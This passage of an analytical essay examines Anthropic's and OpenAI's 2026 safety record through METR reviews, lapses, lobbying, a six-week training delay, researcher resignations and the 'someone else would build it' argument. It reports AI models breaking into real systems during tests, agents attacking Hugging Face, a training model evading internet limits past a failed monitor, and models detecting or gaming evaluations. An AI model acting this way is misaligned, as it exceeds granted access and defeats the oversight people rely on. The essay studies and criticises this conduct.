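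Calvin's criticism is internal because he holds Anthropic to norms it had written down. An immanent critic would also ask why sincere people kept loosening the same clause. Amodei's "Race to the Top" works best for a company in the lead, and a promise to pause matters only when keeping it would mean losing that lead. The theory's case against pausing is therefore strongest exactly when the promise applies. Anthropic's staff could fully believe both the policy and the theory and still end up with the 2026 version.

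### Who decides that the risk is low?

Since the 2026 revision, much of Anthropic's caution depends on its own judgment of the danger. Anthropic explains that judgment in periodic risk reports, and the evaluation group METR has reviewed parts of them. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it.

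In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

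The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and it deserves some credit for letting such a verdict appear. The verdict is still worrying, because a safety argument that depends on models being weak stops holding as they improve, and Anthropic is working to improve them.

METR had more access for its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence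 METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

This reason comes directly from Anthropic's early ideals, though it also protects trade secrets. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way of measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that good results on alignment tests may only mean that a model has learned to pass them. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while such secrecy forces everyone to rely on judgements they can't inspect. Here one kind of caution conflicts with another, and Anthropic could do more to separate them, for instance by letting an outside party decide which redactions are really about acceleration.

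In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR could play that part. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has. The complaint about bias is hard to reconcile with how critical METR's reviews are. But Gyges is right about METR's lack of power, because it can't stop a training run and can publish an unfavourable opinion only if Anthropic lets it.

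Anthropic has also disclosed many lapses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how the company's bioweapon filters did not cover 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models over 11 months. Mowshowitz, in his own *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists others from the same document. Anthropic had let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring, trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour, and exposed models' written reasoning to grading. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what graders like, and then people can no longer use the reasoning to find out what the model is doing.

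More serious problems emerged over the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, and a fourth in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. The company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. According to Calvin, Anthropic had also told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, though it later walked this back. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled the letter better.

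Anthropic has been candid about most of this, and outsiders know about many of the lapses only because the company reported them. But being honest about lapses is not the same as being cautious. Leaving bioweapon filters off for 11 months is careless by any reading of "err on the side of caution".

### Trustees, laws and shareholders

Anthropic's founders expected commercial pressure and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to resist it. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and can choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who was then tracking AI labs' safety commitments, complained in 2024 that Anthropic had not published how large this supermajority had to be, and that outsiders therefore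 couldn't tell whether the trust had any real power.

That complaint about secrecy was fair, but it doesn't show that the trustees are weak. Their choice of directors is also poor evidence of weakness. In 2025 they picked Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who knows a great deal about running a listed company but was not known for work on AI risk. The struggle over Altman at OpenAI showed that legal control of a board may give little real power when staff and investors want something else. Anthropic's trustees have not publicly faced such a test.

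Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In 2024 it asked California to weaken pre-harm enforcement in SB 1047, an ambitious safety bill. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 the company supported SB 53, and Amodei says that it argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. He also opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) explained why the company had so far lobbied mainly for transparency laws and export controls.

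Then, in autumn 2026, a leak revealed a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others, and was not sure it was better than no bill. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better too. By the end of November he was writing that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

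Critics can reasonably ask which of these positions Anthropic's lobbyists will defend in private. But internal critique also did some good here. Calvin appealed to norms that Amodei still accepts, and Amodei answered him at length, thanked him, and publicly took a better position within about a month.

Four of Calvin's other complaints concern Anthropic's business. The company has agreed to deals for $500 billion of computing power, has its own team designing chips, spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and lets Claude lead about a quarter of its AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down. He is right that they don't contradict that call. But Anthropic's ordinary business now requires it to sell enough AI to pay for all that computing power, whether or not its alignment research is going well.

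Shareholders add to the pressure. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Karpf noted its boast of a possible market worth $30 trillion. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the offering raised a record $81 billion and that trading began on 19 November. The buyers must have known about the warnings about AI, but most of them probably did not think they were investing in a company that intended to slow down.

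### Six weeks

Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down a little. It had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it had time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model for capabilities research.

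Anthropic had shown signs of restraint earlier in 2026. In the spring it kept its Mythos model from general release because the model was so good at finding security flaws. After the summer's incidents, Cotra notes, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some of their training. Amodei counts the Mythos delay among the choices that cost the company money. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public can't see.

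Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would give up half its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead estimated how long the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities. The model from his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, suggests a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

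Amodei and Lifland can both be right. Anthropic has delayed one training run but has not stopped its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods and use them when training begins in January. The delay may set Anthropic back a good deal in the race and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. It could still be worthwhile because six weeks of security work might prevent the theft of a dangerous model, even if that model arrives only three days later.

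The waiting periods would do more if Anthropic kept to them. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Lifland estimated the effect of both versions. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran similar calculations for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
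|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. All these figures are very uncertain, and those for 14 days assume that Anthropic makes its experiment permanent. Waiting achieves so little because researchers keep using their current best model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on these estimates his own proposals would gain a few months.

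Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and at first took Amodei to be proposing 50. After reading the details, he decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 was closer. He wants the car to stop. Lifland would also pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China, because he thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. Both judge Anthropic by how dangerous they think AI is, so Amodei, who thinks a full stop is neither possible nor desirable, could reject their conclusions without contradicting himself.

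Others wondered whether the delay was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader suggested that Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of the normal cycle. Anthropic has agreed to admit some embedded evaluators, who could settle the matter by checking the training schedule.

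Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a more basic objection. He argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a race towards better safety, and that other companies follow it in both. If the best safety practice is still far from adequate, as he believes, this is a bad trade. He adds that Anthropic might not need to lead at all. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that is behind can still push others towards better safety, though less strongly. Yet Calvin complained that Anthropic had said "you can't do safety from second place". If the footnote is right, Anthropic could give up more of its lead and still keep some of its good influence.

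Anthropic's position has also changed since 2023, when it wrote that it should act as if making AI safe might prove impossible unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Amodei now writes that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic used to need evidence that safe AI was possible before it could relax, but now it needs evidence that safe AI is impossible before it would stop, and METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would allow it to find such evidence. Anthropic could reply that in 2023 it promised to sound the alarm in the worst case, not to halt alone, and that Amodei has now done so twice. But in 2023 it also planned to go past dangerous thresholds only if it could meet its safety standards, and it has since given up the promise to stop if it can't.

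## What does the testimony of departing researchers show?

Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a frontier lab. OpenAI has never published how much computing power its Superalignment team received, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Former employees can fill some of these gaps, and since 2024 many have resigned and said why. People tend to listen to a researcher who gives up a well-paid job, but that researcher may have seen only a small part of the company, or may have promised not to describe it.

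### OpenAI's departures in 2024

Jan Leike led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time. As Fortune (2024) reported, he also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His most specific complaint was that his team had struggled to get computing power, which OpenAI had publicly promised it. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but few people were in a better position to know what resources his team had.

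Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had left in April because he no longer believed that OpenAI would become more careful as it got closer to AGI. In June he told The New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this and later confirmed it. Kokotajlo had only heard about the missing approval from other people, but his claim was specific enough for someone to check.

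William Saunders left the Superalignment team in February 2024 because he feared that OpenAI was building the Titanic when it should have been running something like the Apollo programme. That September he told a Senate subcommittee that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have financial reasons to keep quiet and few legal duties to share what they know. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks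 that worried the signatories involve nothing illegal. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic, but said the safety argument had begun to feel tedious when the harms from language models had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". That was a fair response to a letter that described no particular incident, but it looks less fair now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face.

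By August, Kokotajlo thought that resignations had decimated OpenAI's AGI safety staff. He told Fortune (2024) that those who remained were increasingly marginal, though he admitted that he couldn't see what was happening inside the company. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, had also left for Anthropic, but he said that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving. A critic therefore can't treat every departure from a safety team as a protest.

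Rosie Campbell resigned later that year with milder criticism than Leike's. She had spent almost three and a half years at OpenAI and decided to leave after her close colleague Miles Brundage left and the company dissolved his AGI Readiness team. In a message quoted by Futurism, she said that she had always been strongly driven by the mission of safe and beneficial AGI, but that some of the changes over the past year had unsettled her.

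### The exit agreements

In May 2024, just after Leike resigned, the news site Vox explained why so few of OpenAI's former employees had criticised it. People who left had to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to disparage the company or to reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo had refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

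Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. As chief executive, he was responsible for what the documents he signed allowed, even if he didn't read them closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from their promise not to disparage the company. Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements. It admitted this in July 2024 and said that people who had signed could now disclose that they had done so and raise safety concerns.

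OpenAI's terms affect how much anyone can infer from the years before 2024. If a company pays people not to criticize it, their silence isn't evidence that they had no criticisms. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 but didn't reveal that he had signed the standard agreement until September 2026, when someone asked him directly. By then he had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He explained at length why he hadn't mentioned it before, and said he disagreed with the usual account of what the agreement meant legally and in practice. He had no OpenAI shares by the time he went to work for the US government, and has none now.

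Christiano therefore wrote his 2023 defence of RLHF while under an agreement not to disparage the company that had turned RLHF into a product. Nothing suggests that the agreement changed his argument, which included some unflattering estimates of his own influence. But his readers would have wanted to know about it, and because it was secret, they couldn't tell which other former employees had signed one. One person who questioned him initially took his silence as a bad sign for a director who might one day have to blow the whistle, but later found his explanation reasonable.

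### Sharma and Hitzig

Two researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in a public letter that the "world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI and bioterrorism. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he was proud of his work and wanted to write and study poetry. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". He also described pressure to set aside what matters most (Tech Brew, 2026).

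Like Campbell with OpenAI, Sharma judged Anthropic by its own values, but he named no decision in which it had ignored them. Perhaps he was being discreet, or describing something people feel in any ambitious organisation. Without an example, Anthropic had no specific charge to answer, and Global News reported no reply from the company.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay because the company was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she argued that advertising based on these disclosures could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. She had joined to help OpenAI deal with problems before they arose, but thought it had "stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". She also worried that it might already be eroding its own principles to keep people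 using the product.

Altman had said in 2024 that he disliked advertisements and would use them as a "last resort". He did not answer Hitzig directly, but a few days earlier, replying to an Anthropic commercial that mocked the advertisements, he had argued that they pay for free access. His defence fits OpenAI's promise of broad benefit, which many people could not enjoy if they had to pay, but it doesn't answer Hitzig's question about what an advertiser could do with someone's confessions. The advertisements were public, so readers could check her main fact, and her case depends less on insider status than Leike's does.

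### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached far more people than any of these. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he said that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he thought, understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

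Coxon judged both companies by the beliefs about AI's dangers that their leaders had expressed in public, and didn't accuse either of breaking a written promise. His comparison comes close to an experiment nobody could run. By his account, staff at Anthropic take the danger very seriously and staff at OpenAI take it less seriously, yet both labs are racing. If he was right, hypocrisy may explain some of what OpenAI does, but it can't explain Anthropic, where sincere people act on the theory that they should go faster because they are careful. His criticism of Anthropic is therefore immanent, while his complaint about OpenAI is mostly that people there don't take the company's own warnings to heart.

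In *Scoop*, an Axios interview published that week, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because people under pressure to race have to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He said models now detect when someone is testing them, and that this was an ordinary part of the job for staff.

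Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He therefore left with none, just before a public offering that was expected to value the company at up to $2 trillion. He told Axios that this meant he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could conceivably benefit if Anthropic looked bad, but he had criticised OpenAI just as publicly. His short stay made him a more disinterested witness but a less informed one.

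Neither company immediately answered questions from Huamani (2026) for *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, but three of Coxon's former colleagues responded. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

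Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who has defended Christiano's choices on RLHF, replied in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thinks companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers can nudge AI towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align it. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

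These replies are better evidence than the resignation itself, because Hubinger and Marks know more about alignment at Anthropic than someone who had been there for four months, and they were still working for a company that was about to sell its shares. Admitting that there is no plan to control a powerful product would also be a strange way to advertise it, though some people suspect that talk of extinction is meant as advertising. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and the missing plan, but denied that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

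*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how far the warnings spread. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about one million for Sharma's, though Leike was more senior and had said much the same thing. One explanation is that the American public had turned against data centres in the meantime. Another is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep repeating it. This can happen to true beliefs as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claims.

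### Robinson and the three dismissals

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the safety team's work on transparency, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. Although he had also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, he argued that rules alone would not be enough. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that his colleagues were clever and hard-working, but that the company's sprint from one launch to the next kept it from taking enough care.

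The Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026), in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, reports his statement that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of safety in aviation, nuclear power or finance. He also pointed to a failure after OpenAI had strengthened its controls following the attack on Hugging Face. A model in training got round limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down, which it was supposed to do. OpenAI had reported this failure itself. His statement about his colleagues is harder to check, since a company with thousands of employees may have such experts whom he never met, but he oversaw its safety reports and ought to have met them.

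*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's response, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI said it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week, it cancelled the launch of a new version of Astra that had failed its safety tests. The cancellation is evidence that OpenAI will not launch whatever it has built. But Robinson was mainly criticising the method of finding problems and then fixing them, and a late cancellation is still an example of that method.

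Robinson's argument starts from a claim by Christiano, a director of OpenAI's own foundation, who had written a few weeks earlier that rapid progress might soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Robinson replied that if this is true, the era of trial and error should end, because nobody can learn from an irreversible error. He wanted labs to work like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. The comparison with other industries is external criticism, but his objection to iterative deployment is immanent, because he uses OpenAI's own account of the danger to show that the company's usual method is no longer suitable.

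In the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR, said OpenAI had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack.

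In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave OpenAI's safety committees a detailed defence. Korbak had been METR's technical contact while staff were still working out the rules. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over limits on AI whose reasoning people can't monitor, and had discussed this work with board members and senior executives. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She asked for this access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

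OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, who left in July, didn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, but said the kind of information mattered a great deal. The three feared most that other employees would no longer know what they could safely say to colleagues or outside experts. They also worried that OpenAI might use the firings as an excuse to keep outside evaluators away, but it let four groups begin work inside the company in November. Outsiders can't measure whether staff have become more cautious about speaking.

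### Leave, stay or refuse?

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and complain, which he calls voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people try voice for longer before they leave. But the people who care most about quality often leave first, and they are usually the best at complaining. OpenAI's 2024 departures fit this pattern. When Leike left, the company broke up his team, and when it dissolved Brundage's team, Campbell, who had worked with him, had less reason to stay.

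But exit can also make voice stronger. OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Coxon's resignation led Hubinger and Marks to say things in public that most people had never heard from Anthropic employees. Exit works best when the person leaving has a reputation for patience. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, calls him principled and pragmatic, and writes that people should take notice when someone like that decides a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside".

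Hirschman also saw that some organisations produce harms nobody can escape by leaving. A researcher who leaves an AI lab still lives in the world its models affect. She may feel that she has to stay to prevent the worst, and the worse the lab becomes, the stronger this reason will seem. The argument is dangerous because it can justify staying however bad the lab gets. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's government. Their colleagues treated them as official dissenters, which eased the dissenters' consciences and made their objections easy to predict and ignore. A lab's safety team could end up in the same position.

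Christiano has chosen to argue for change from inside. When he joined the foundation's board, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three. He also softened his public writing because he was now a director. Some people thought this a sensible division of labour, in which a few thoughtful people give up some freedom to speak publicly in return for influence, while the rest stay independent. Others found it absurd that anyone should have to choose between influence and speaking freely.

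Around the time Coxon resigned, people in the field were also debating whether employees should stay but refuse to do work they think harmful, and dare the company to fire them. Supporters argued that a refusal is a burden every day it continues, that colleagues would see it, and that "they fired him because he refused" makes a better headline than a resignation. One early OpenAI employee said he had intended from his first day to do no capabilities work and had got away with it, though he thought his manager and the culture of the time were unusual.

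The opponents replied that a rich company would not need to fire such a person. It could give her harmless work and wait for a mistake that justified dismissal. Outsiders can see that someone has left, but they can't check whether an employee is refusing harmful work. Her presence may also make the company look more respectable. Harmful tasks are also hard to identify when a safety improvement can help sell the product.

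Korbak, Wang and Balesni were doing their jobs rather than refusing to, so their dismissals did not test this plan. But the dismissals do support one of the objections. Afterwards, the three had to spend much of their letter explaining an email account and the rules for talking to METR, when they would surely rather have written only about monitoring AI.

### How far to believe the witnesses

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. Suppose that each year 1 per cent of the staff at any large company decide it is reckless and leave, however well it behaves. A lab with 5,000 employees would lose 50 of them a year, enough for a resignation essay almost every week. The number of protests alone therefore shows very little, and critics need to know what the people who stayed think. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition for tools to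 pace AI development. They did not all think OpenAI was reckless, but worry about the speed of AI is clearly not confined to those who quit.

The claims also differ a good deal in how far anyone can check them.

| Claim | Kind of claim | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval (Kokotajlo) | Fact he heard from others | Microsoft confirmed it |
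| The Superalignment team struggled for computing power (Leike) | Fact from his own work | OpenAI's unpublished records |
| A monitor raised the alarm but didn't stop a model (Robinson) | Fact about a known incident | OpenAI's own report |
| OpenAI's staff haven't absorbed what is at stake (Coxon) | Judgement of colleagues | Comparison with other employees' accounts |
| Pressure to race will make Anthropic cut corners (Coxon) | Forecast | Anthropic's later conduct |
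| AI could kill everyone within about ten years (Coxon and Hubinger) | Forecast | Not in time to help |

Insiders have an advantage over outsiders on the facts and judgements in this table, but a much smaller one on the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute, recently put the chance of extinction from AI smarter than people at around 50 per cent. That is five times Hubinger's lower limit, though both men know the field extremely well. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. These researchers were not chosen because they had quit in protest, so their answers are a useful check, although they are also guesses.

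The insiders' agreement with one another is also weaker evidence than it first looks, because many of them came through the same movement, read the same forums and worked with the same people. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because AI frightened them, so we should expect its senior staff to be more worried than its new ones. When Hubinger, Marks and Benton all say that their colleagues fear extinction, that is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but it doesn't give us three independent measurements of the danger. Leike and Robinson both described product launches crowding out care, and their agreement counts for more because they worked on different teams and left more than two years apart.

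Money makes this testimony harder to assess, though less than cynics claim. Readers of Robinson's essay complained that employees raise moral objections only once their shares have vested, and some wanted every such essay to disclose how much the writer had earned. Disclosure is a good idea because it would help readers judge who had something to gain. But as one defender of Robinson pointed out, a person without savings may not dare to speak, and having enough money to speak doesn't make someone's statement false. Kokotajlo and Coxon showed that they were sincere by risking or giving up shares, though this doesn't show that they were right.

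Resignations have also revealed less than the companies' own disclosures. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but a month earlier the company had reported that its bioweapon filters had missed millions of exchanges. The most alarming facts about the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI and from METR's investigation. This is partly because companies can search their own records, while a former employee can share only what she remembers and is legally allowed to repeat. But the disclosures reveal little about what staff thought they were doing. Former employees can describe that, and it matters a great deal to an immanent critic.

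Most of the people who left OpenAI held it to its own mission. Leike reminded the company that it was "shouldering an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity", Hitzig wanted it to return to the questions she had joined to answer, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission". Coxon went further and rejected the idea that a responsible company should try to reach superintelligence first. Robinson questioned what some superintelligence enthusiasts hope for. He described a supposedly good future in which machines would look at New York or Chicago as people look at an anthill, and said he did not want his children to live in it.

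In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport rejects the mission completely. He is a computer scientist who has never belonged to the movement, and he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. But he thinks agents are dangerous when they have hacking tools and few safeguards and run unsupervised for days, and he says the labs could stop building them and lose almost no revenue. In his view, they continue because they believe they are summoning a kind of god. He accuses Hubinger and Marks of announcing that they have no interest in stopping, which neither of them said. Still, his anger shows how their statements sound to someone who has never accepted the reasons for building the technology and doesn't consider "we are trying our best" an answer.

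## Does "someone else would build it anyway" answer the charge?

Coxon says Anthropic's staff keep racing because they believe no competitor would be as responsible. This is the counterfactual defence, the argument that taking part is justified because someone less careful would otherwise do the same. If it is right, a lab that builds dangerous AI may be acting on the ideal of caution rather than betraying it, and critics who want the lab to stop have not thought about who would carry on.

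People who use this defence begin by saying that powerful AI is coming whether or not their lab builds it, and recent history gives them some support. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo from August 2026, uses the research group Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to compare the leading labs with those behind them. In July 2024, a model that Meta gave away was one point behind Anthropic's best. A year later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, matched OpenAI's o3. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all stopped in 2024, others could have continued from nearly the same level of capability.

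The defenders then argue that a careful developer at the frontier can study the newest models and set standards, which an abstainer can't. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted weaker versions of Anthropic's safety policy, though xAI did not follow, as noted in the same reply to Ngo. A leading lab can also influence the law. In January 2026 Amodei argued that regulation should start with transparency rules for every frontier company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, binds xAI, but only to a safety framework that xAI writes itself.

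Anyone who claims to support differential progress has agreed to be judged by the difference her work makes, so asking what would have happened without her is a fair way to apply that ideal. But the fact that someone else would have done the same work can't excuse a broken promise.

### A worked example

Whether joining the race reduces the danger depends on numbers that nobody knows, but invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careful lab stays out. If the lab enters, it has a 40 per cent chance of taking the lead, which would lower the risk to 12 per cent. If it fails to lead, it only speeds up the race and raises the risk to 24 per cent.

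With entry, the overall risk is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 24 = 19.2 per cent. That is slightly below 20 per cent, so a cautious lab should enter, even though it will more likely than not make things worse. But if the faster race raised the risk to 26 per cent, the overall risk would be 20.4 per cent and the lab should stay out. The table shows the point at which entry stops helping if one estimate changes and the others stay the same.

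| Estimate (invented) | Value in the example | Entry stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the lab stays out | 20% | Below 19.2% |
| Chance that the lab leads if it enters | 40% | Below about 33.3% |
| Risk if it enters and leads | 12% | Above 14% |
| Risk if it enters and doesn't lead | 24% | Above about 25.3% |

A founder would have to know most of these figures to within a couple of percentage points, but even Hubinger's and Irving's estimates of extinction risk may be 40 points apart.

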